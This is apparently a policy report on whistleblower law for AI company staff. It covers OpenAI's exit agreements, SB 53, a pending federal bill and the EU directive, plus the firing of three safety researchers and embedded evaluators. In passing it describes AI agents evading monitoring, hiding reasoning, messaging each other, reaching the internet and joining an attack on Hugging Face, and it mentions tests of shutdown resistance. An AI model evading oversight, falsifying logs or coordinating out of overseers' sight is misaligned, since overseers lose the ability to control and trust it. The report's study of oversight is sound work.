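OpenAI's exit papers included a broad confidentiality promise and a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. The non-disparagement clause had no end date and, as Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), covered even criticism based on facts that were already public. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there. Vox, which broke the story, reported that the agreement also barred anyone who signed it from revealing that it existed.

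Each term made the others more effective. The threat to their equity gave departing employees a strong reason to sign, and because the promise never expired, signing once kept them quiet permanently. The secrecy protected the arrangement from criticism. When former employees said nothing against OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell, as in Dye's model, whether they had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. Current staff didn't know about the terms either, because the people who could have warned them had promised not to.

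Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024, taking a financial risk that few people can afford. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

OpenAI backed down within days of the first reports. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause embarrassed him and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity. The company apologised, promised to drop the terms from future contracts and told former employees it would not hold them to the old ones. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but this is little evidence that the threat was harmless, because people who signed to keep their equity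 gave the company no reason to take it back.

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Bullock works, points out that the law that had let OpenAI propose such contracts did not change. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee can't know in advance whether a court will enforce hers.

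### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested pay.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
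3. They would let staff raise concerns in public, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth request was the most contentious because it would protect people who reveal company secrets. The signatories accepted that employees should try an anonymous channel first, but only once their company had a proper one.

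Lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers also wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They argued that OpenAI's agreements broke securities rules, including one against contracts that stop people from reporting to the commission. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI maintained that its policy was never meant to prevent such reports.

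Although the SEC exists to protect investors, the whistleblowers took their complaint there because it had a rule against contracts that gag employees. No federal agency had an equivalent rule for AI safety, so they could more easily complain to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements than about the dangers of AI.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower law usually protects someone who reports a crime or another violation. California's general statute, which covers most frontier developers' employees, works this way. A researcher who reports a dangerous model may not be able to name any law the company has broken.

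Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, misstates the test results and releases the model. In 2025, they thought it highly uncertain whether the company would have broken any law. SB 53 has since banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which covers the misstated results. But releasing the model with weak safeguards might still be legal if the company's own safety framework allowed it.

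The law can take years to catch up. Napster, the file-sharing service, started in 1999, and in 2005 the courts were still deciding whether its successors were legal.

Some existing laws protect people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. US federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, railway workers can report hazardous conditions, and Illinois gives similar protection to employees generally. In *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The figure is evidence of how much insiders can see, but it may not apply to AI, because fraud is a crime and usually leaves financial records, whereas whether a model is dangerous is often a matter of judgment.

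### California, Congress and the European Union

SB 53's employee provisions took effect in January 2026. The table compares them with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in Congress, and with the EU's Whistleblower Directive.

| | California (SB 53 and general employment law) | Proposed federal Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | All employees who report violations; only "covered employees" who report dangers that break no law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff, and relatives or colleagues who could suffer for the report |
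| What they can report | Violations of law, including SB 53; a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act (since August 2, 2026) and of certain other EU laws |
| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate; for violations, any government agency | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public under certain conditions |
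| Remedies | Damages, legal fees and an early court order; a state fine of up to $10,000 per violation | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages including legal costs | Compensation and interim relief, with details left to each country |
| Burden of proof | The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment; the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The same | The employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm; the employer must prove that it had a justified reason |

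Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and 22 groups sent its chair a letter of support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

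In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is quick, but a single senator can stop a bill by objecting, and KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes members of both parties blocking a range of bills this way. The whistleblower bill was still pending on November 5. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but that won't necessarily hurt the bill, since Democrats co-sponsored it.

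In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can stay anonymous even when the office sends them questions through a secure inbox. For the first eight months, however, the EU's whistleblower directive did not cover such breaches, so people who reported them lacked its legal protection.

The directive also requires those who receive reports to acknowledge them within 7 days and respond on their substance within 3 months. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the AI Office's channel, think people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen. SB 53 sets no such deadlines for the attorney general.

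### An engineer whose managers decide not to report

Suppose an engineer in California learns that a model her company uses internally has repeatedly evaded its monitoring. Nobody has been hurt, and her managers have decided not to tell the state.

Like any employee, she could report that the company broke the law by concealing a critical safety incident. But because nobody was hurt, the evasion can count as such an incident only under the deception clause in Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The Hugging Face agents came close to meeting that clause. A model that switched off an alert and falsified the log might qualify, but one that only wrote down less of its reasoning probably would not, even if the monitor missed just as much.

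She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law, even if she turns out to be wrong. A court would therefore ask whether a sensible engineer could have read the evidence as she did.

Knowing when to complain is harder. The company has 15 days from discovery to file its report, so on day 10 it hasn't yet missed a deadline. By day 16 her managers may have decided to file after all without telling her, and she can't check because incident reports are confidential. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, since otherwise employees may go to the attorney general needlessly.

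She could also report the danger itself, without claiming that anyone broke a law, but only if she is a covered employee, which SB 53 defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She probably qualifies if she maintains the monitoring system, but may not if she noticed the problem while using the model to write code. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide.

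Even a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger stems from a catastrophic risk, and a few evasions that harmed nobody are weak evidence of a risk that large. New York's general whistleblower law covers a risk of significant harm to one person. Once the deadline has passed, most engineers in her position are therefore safer reporting the violation than the danger.

The federal bill would not require the engineer to estimate casualties, and it would let her go to any member of Congress. But concealing an incident from California is not a violation of federal law, so she would have to argue that her company failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), but they want Congress to delete those words. They expect employers to point to any response,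 however superficial, and claim that the employee had no protection. Her managers could say that they had discussed the problem and adjusted the monitor.

The objection is sound, although the bill also protects an employee whose report turns out to be wrong if she reasonably believed it. She would have to show that she had good grounds for thinking the response was inadequate, which is easier than proving it was inadequate.

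Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could remove part of the difficulty. Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, the act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It would also require companies to report safety incidents. If Congress passed both bills, concealing a reportable incident would violate federal law, and the engineer could report it without arguing about the company's response.

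In Europe she would have to connect the evasion to a breach of the AI Act. The evasion may not count as a serious incident if it caused no injuries or damage, but she could argue that the company had neglected its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. It would help her that the directive covers reasonable suspicions and attempts to conceal a breach. She would find it harder to show that the Act applied if the company used the model only internally and had never put it on the European market. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but she would probably depend on American law if she lost her job.

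### A contractor with the same information

If the engineer is a contractor, SB 53 gives her no protection. Developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so this excludes some of the people most likely to see a failure. An earlier draft covered contractors, but an analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments. LawAI notes that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat her as an employee, but she would risk her livelihood by relying on that.

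The federal bill protects independent contractors, but it may leave out employees of outside testing organisations, because the developer neither employs them nor contracts with them personally. Gitau and colleagues want to protect anyone who gets access to a company's unpublished AI systems under a written agreement.

Corporate fraud law shows how much such definitions matter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. According to Grassley, whom Gitau and colleagues cite, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

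The EU directive covers contractors and the staff of subcontractors, so a contractor in Europe would have about the same protection as an employee.

### Going to a journalist

SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect an engineer who tells a journalist what she saw, even if the danger is imminent. The federal bill wouldn't protect her either. The EU directive can protect her, for example if she first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believed the breach posed an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

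Experts disagree about whether American law should follow. Abra Ganz and Karl Koch co-wrote both the best-practice guide and the critique of the federal bill, which appeared in the same month and seem to conflict. In the guide, they advise against a right to public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in the United States. In the critique, they recommend one when official channels have failed, would be futile, or would be too slow for an imminent and serious danger. The guide's position may be more politically practical, since the bill has yet to pass. The critique's position is closer to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, and it covers cases in which officials ignore a warning.

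### What a dismissed employee could recover

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and an employee in a similar position might not be able to prove why she lost her job.

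Both SB 53 and the federal bill take account of this difficulty. An employee only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the timing can help her show it. The company then has to provide strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But these rules protect her only if the law covers her report. A concern about child safety, however serious, will seldom involve a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so an employee would have to connect it to a violation of some law.

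California also lets an employee ask a judge for a temporary order as soon as she can show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated her rights, according to the statute reproduced by FindLaw. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten her colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The federal bill has no such provision. An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court only if she had no final decision after 180 days. That wait is three times as long as the 60 days that someone on an H-1B work visa usually has to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

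The federal bill's promise of double back pay is less generous than it looks, because the bill doesn't mention equity and courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity, according to Gitau and colleagues. If a court doubled only the salary, such an engineer would receive 86% to 112% of the total pay she had lost. The doubling would roughly make up for the missing equity, but not for any rise in its value. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include equity explicitly.

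California's maximum fine of $10,000 is 0.002% of the minimum yearly revenue that makes a company a large frontier developer. A lawsuit by the employee would worry a company more, and the publicity might too.

### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those whom the report accuses. In principle, this prevents a middle manager from keeping a report from the directors. But a report could take up to three months to reach them, and about six weeks passed between an OpenAI team's discovery of the agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face.

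In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer describes the policy as quite general, with few specific guarantees. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a whistleblower sued.

That same month, Anthropic described a different arrangement in its safety framework, under which staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying it out. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to board members. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. It had acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its earlier agreements were unclear about this. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish a full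 whistleblowing policy.

Anthropic's arrangement avoids OpenAI's conflict of interest between investigating a complaint and defending the company against it. But the officer is still part of management, and the arrangement guarantees a route to the board only for complaints about the officer. The engineer whose managers decided to stay silent would want to go straight to someone who took no part in that decision. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the channel, independently of executives and lawyers, and that people reporting concerns be able to contact the board directly.

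Anonymity may also offer little protection in practice. If only eight people can see the monitoring logs, an anonymous report about them has only eight possible authors, and LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify the reporter. The law requires only good faith to use the internal channel, but it requires reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

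Little is known about how much employees trust these channels. All the "Right to Warn" signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests fear, but they signed before the company published its policy. Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants companies to publish how often people use their channels and what happens to the reports. OpenAI had not committed to doing so when Transformer wrote about it. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, responded to his group's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

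Covered employees should become more aware of their rights, because SB 53 requires developers to inform them. A developer can either post a notice or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure the employee acknowledges it. A developer that sends individual notices must first decide who is covered, so employees would at least learn whether their employer thinks they are.

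### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Companies have a legitimate reason to fear broad whistleblower protections. LawAI warns that if the law shielded every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's employee to obtain the rival's model weights. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

These risks are much smaller when a report goes to the government in confidence. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people from liability if they reveal a trade secret confidentially to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. If the engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 may protect her job, but the federal immunity doesn't clearly cover the technical details she would need to explain it. She could leave out model weights and code, though officials might then find it harder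 to judge how serious the danger is.

Employees can also be wrong, as the engineer would be if she had seen only part of the evidence or mistaken an authorised test for an evasion. A false alarm takes up the company's time and may damage its reputation, and an employee who expects to be dismissed could file a report to make it harder to dismiss her. The reasonable-belief standard excludes reports with no sensible basis, and California still lets a company discipline someone for unrelated conduct. Requiring employees to be certain would do more damage, because the people who could establish the facts are often the managers who decided not to report.

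Confidential reports also limit the harm from mistakes, if the recipient can tell a real danger from a misunderstanding. California is poorly prepared to handle such reports. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and both the attorney general's office and the Office of Emergency Services need access to AI specialists. Without specialists, officials might investigate a company over a harmless test or dismiss a well-founded warning.

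## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

Outside evaluators such as METR have the AI specialists that California's offices lack, but SB 53 doesn't protect employees who talk to them. Those employees depend on their employer's permission, and its limits may be unclear. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after a leak investigation that looked into their contact with an outside researcher. The three say such contact was part of their work. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

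### From a press report to three dismissals

Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, with Wang and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the co-authors. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of the Wall Street Journal's account from late October, describes how they pursued the subject inside the company.

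In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

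Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak also talked to him, on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions, including how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents.

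Within weeks of the article, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with the outside researcher to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

The Journal broke the news that day. OpenAI confirmed that three people had left, but Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* noted that the company had not confirmed their names. The outside organisation and the material also remained unidentified. On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, urging the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support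 open dialogue between its safety researchers and outsiders. OpenAI had already told staff in a memo that it "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. On October 9 it publicly defended the dismissals.

### The two accounts compared

The Indian Express (2026) prints Korbak's post and OpenAI's statement in full. The table combines them with the Journal's account, Financial Express's extracts from the letter, and an NPR report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

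| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | Korbak heard that it was how he communicated with METR; Balesni, that he spoke too much to outside safety groups; Wang, that she had accessed an executive's email | All three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", more than once |
| Outside contact | It was part of their jobs, and they stayed within company norms | Many researchers work productively with outside groups; the misconduct went beyond work with an evaluator |
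| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company and were not The Information's source | They mishandled sensitive information; OpenAI has not said what it was |
| The executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this at once | The access itself was not a problem |
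| Explanation | They received nothing in writing | It generally keeps individual employment matters private |
| Safety advocacy | Korbak and Balesni believe it was the reason | It played no part |

Both sides agree on most of the events, including that Korbak worked with METR on OpenAI's behalf, that employees used Signal, and that Wang could open the executive's inbox. They disagree about whether the researchers shared anything confidential and whether they had permission. Both sides could be sincere. Balesni might have removed everything he considered secret from his proposal and still revealed something, because a request that companies avoid a particular design can suggest that one of them is building it.

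The most serious allegation, that the three gave confidential information to an outside safety organisation, first came from unnamed sources in the Journal. OpenAI's public statements are vaguer. Balesni is the only source for the claim that investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

Outsiders cannot establish who The Information's source was, what the researchers shared, or exactly what their managers had approved. The Signal messages might have shown some of this, but if they have disappeared, neither side can use them as proof.

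According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI did not directly answer a question about which policies the three researchers had violated. This is the weakest part of its account, and the company could address it by publishing the policies it calls clear, without revealing a secret or anyone's personal details.

### Whether the dismissals were retaliation

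All three had recently criticised the direction of AI development in public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post by Korbak, who wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, finds the stated reasons weak and probably a pretext, since they differed from person to person even though all three were dismissed at the same time. But a security team that had finished a single inquiry might also schedule the meetings at the same time, so that nobody could warn the others.

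An earlier dismissal makes some observers more suspicious. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal reports his account that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also criticised the company's security, but OpenAI says this was unrelated to his dismissal. The two cases are strikingly similar, but the motive in his is also disputed, so it can't prove much about this one.

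There is also evidence against retaliation. The leak investigation gave OpenAI a reason to examine these employees that had nothing to do with their opinions. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that, according to the researchers' own letter, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a July petition for an industry-wide slowdown, so signing it cannot explain why the company dismissed these three. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but by late October the company had announced a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood.

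Balesni has considered a less sinister explanation for the dismissals, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wishes it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That explanation seems at least as plausible as deliberate punishment. Employees who regularly talk to outside researchers are natural suspects after a leak, so an investigation can affect safety staff most even if nobody wants to silence them. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI punished dissent, made a mistake or acted on a real breach.

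### How unclear rules silence permitted contact

The dismissals can deter other employees regardless of OpenAI's motive. Colleagues know that three safety researchers lost their jobs, two of them apparently over contact with outsiders, but they don't know what the three did wrong, so they have to avoid anything that might resemble it. Mowshowitz points out that Aschenbrenner, by his own account, was told exactly which action got him dismissed. That made OpenAI look worse, but it gave his colleagues a clearer idea of what to avoid.

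Suppose an employee is allowed to talk to an evaluator but thinks each message carries a 1% risk that someone will later call it a violation. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accusation over 100 messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Assuming independence probably overstates the risk, because one misunderstood rule could affect many messages at once. Even so, the employees who talk to evaluators most face the greatest risk.

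An accusation would harm her personally, while the benefit of a well-informed evaluator goes mostly to other people. The safest course is to answer questions narrowly and volunteer nothing. An evaluator who doesn't know that a set of logs exists won't ask for it, and may mistake her silence for a lack of concerns.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and was describing what others had told him, so this is limited evidence. Mowshowitz observed that people at OpenAI had not commented, which could reflect fear, loyalty or ordinary legal caution. OpenAI could investigate by comparing how often its staff contacted evaluators before and after October 1, or by letting an outsider run an anonymous survey of staff.

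In its statement, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Wang says she opened one email by accident and reported it immediately. Employees would find the promise more reassuring if they understood why that forgiveness hadn't helped her.

### Why a company guards its designs

OpenAI has good reasons to investigate leaks. A competitor that learns how a new model works can save months of research, and employees sometimes take secrets to rivals. On November 27, OpenAI claimed that Apple had obtained OpenAI's hardware plans by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

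OpenAI also faces a threat from spies. The Free Press Journal reports that a Saudi national was arrested on suspicion of bugging the company's meeting rooms, weeks before the newspaper's article on the three researchers. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* reports that, some years earlier, a hacker entered an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. Aschenbrenner argued that the company's security left it vulnerable to foreign governments.

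Secrecy can also serve safety. Pachocki worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If Astra's design makes reasoning harder to read, leaking it could help competitors copy the kind of technique that Korbak and Balesni wanted companies to avoid.

But people outside the company also need to know something about the design. An evaluator doesn't need the technical plans to test how often a monitor catches misbehaviour, but she may need to know what the company intends to change before she can judge whether the next model will be even harder to monitor.

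### Whistleblower law on each version of the facts

By the researchers' account, Balesni and Korbak raised their concerns inside OpenAI, including with people senior enough to receive protected reports under SB 53. Both probably qualify as covered employees because of their safety work, and Wang may too. But their warning that future designs could make models impossible to monitor may be too general to count as a report of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Their complaint that METR was getting too little access is even less likely to qualify, unless it also alleged a violation of law.

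If a court found that one of their warnings was protected and had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. It could no longer just cite trust in general terms, although the court might keep the details from the public.

SB 53 would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR or Balesni's with Greenblatt, even if OpenAI had approved every word, because evaluators are not on its list of recipients. They are not on the pending federal bill's list either. The "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to allow reports to a suitable independent organisation, which might have covered METR.

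OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information. If that means they gave Greenblatt secret designs, the federal immunity for whistleblowers who reveal trade secrets wouldn't protect them, because it covers only confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers. OpenAI could then have fired them lawfully even if they were right about the danger. But proof of a breach might not decide the case if they had also made a protected report. A court would consider whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way, such as those who used Signal for work but hadn't criticised the company.

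### What written rules would have to specify

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". In October Anthropic announced such a rule for its own staff. Under this rule, they should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which the company considers likely to leak.

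A rule of sharing by default, with listed exceptions, is much easier to follow than a general duty to be careful. Under such a rule, Balesni would have known where the limit was, but his concern was about architectures, the subject Anthropic excludes. A company that closes off a topic therefore needs to provide another way to raise related dangers. It could clear a few evaluators to see the designs, or let staff describe how a design affects monitoring without explaining how the design works.

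The rules would also have to specify whether permission applies to a person, an organisation or a project. Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist, a METR contractor and the author of a proposal about OpenAI's field of research. Permission to discuss the Hugging Face logs with him did not obviously extend to model designs.

Employees need to know which messaging apps they may use, how long to keep their messages, and when the company may inspect a personal phone. A complete record would let OpenAI trace a leak and help an innocent employee prove what she had written. OpenAI should understand why employees would worry about phone inspections, since it has accused Apple of continuing to access former employees' personal devices.

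When an employee is unsure what is allowed, a named person should answer in writing within a few days, and an employee who follows that answer should not be punished even if it turns out to be wrong. Balesni's side says he checked with his managers throughout. If he had their approval in writing, there would be less to dispute. New restrictions should apply only to later conduct, because the letter, as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, maintains that the three acted "within the working norms of the time".

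Finally, the rules should distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate disclosure and set a deadline for reporting mistakes. Before dismissing anyone for a violation, the company should give written reasons and let someone outside the employee's management chain review them. Otherwise, more detailed rules could make retaliation easier, because a manager who wanted to remove a critic would have more violations to choose from.

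## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Clear rules about contact matter most for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, data or staff. Most evaluators see much less. For example, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 over an online connection, though OpenAI also let METR read the model's written reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report, which came out on June 26.

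By then a team at OpenAI had known for about a month that agents in training were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. METR could hardly have discovered this by testing Sol, however long it tried, because the evidence was in OpenAI's training records and in a few employees' memories.

### What an evaluator can learn on the inside

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, draws the same lesson from the Hugging Face attack. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model comes too late to catch problems during internal use. The danger also depends on how the company oversees the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Astra often did.

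An evaluator inside the company can read records of ordinary work, where the AI had less reason to suspect a test. She can find out who received an alert and what they did about it. She can also see which tests the company ran but never published, which removes the uncertainty that, in Dye's model, lets developers hide bad results.

Training data can change the meaning of a published score. Suppose two models each allow a user to shut them down in 100 of 100 tests, but one developer had trained its model on nearly identical exercises. That model's perfect score may show little more than that it learned the exercises. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who uses resistance to shutdown as his example of a result that outsiders cannot interpret without the training data and logs.

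### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders a much closer look at OpenAI. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days there over three visits, the first lasting two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). According to METR (2026), OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information.

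OpenAI had a veto over most of the report because almost everything the outside evaluators learned was non-public. It evidently didn't use the veto to hide the main findings, because the published version describes hundreds of agents joining the attack. But Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack, so a report that omitted the agents would not have deceived anyone. A company has more freedom to redact findings about an incident that no outsider has heard of.

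METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for another exercise. Between July 21 and August 11, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards.

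OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, and the public received a broad summary ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether the most worrying findings had been removed.

### What the companies promised in September

On September 12 Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warned that the evaluations might still achieve little if evaluators lacked sufficient access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions.

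"Employee-like access" is ambiguous because what employees can see depends on their jobs. Even the leaders handling OpenAI's July 5 incident hadn't known about the agents' message board. In October, METR proposed a more exact standard of access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones reports that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools. Employees can also search their colleagues' messages and ask them what went wrong last week, which may be as useful as seeing the code.

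### The four agreements of November 16

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements from the evaluators' side. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms for all four extensively. In the table, a dash means the length is missing.

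| Evaluator | Question | Access | Length | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, relevant training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its own tests and monitors miss? | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and test runs, monitoring records | – | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
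| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |
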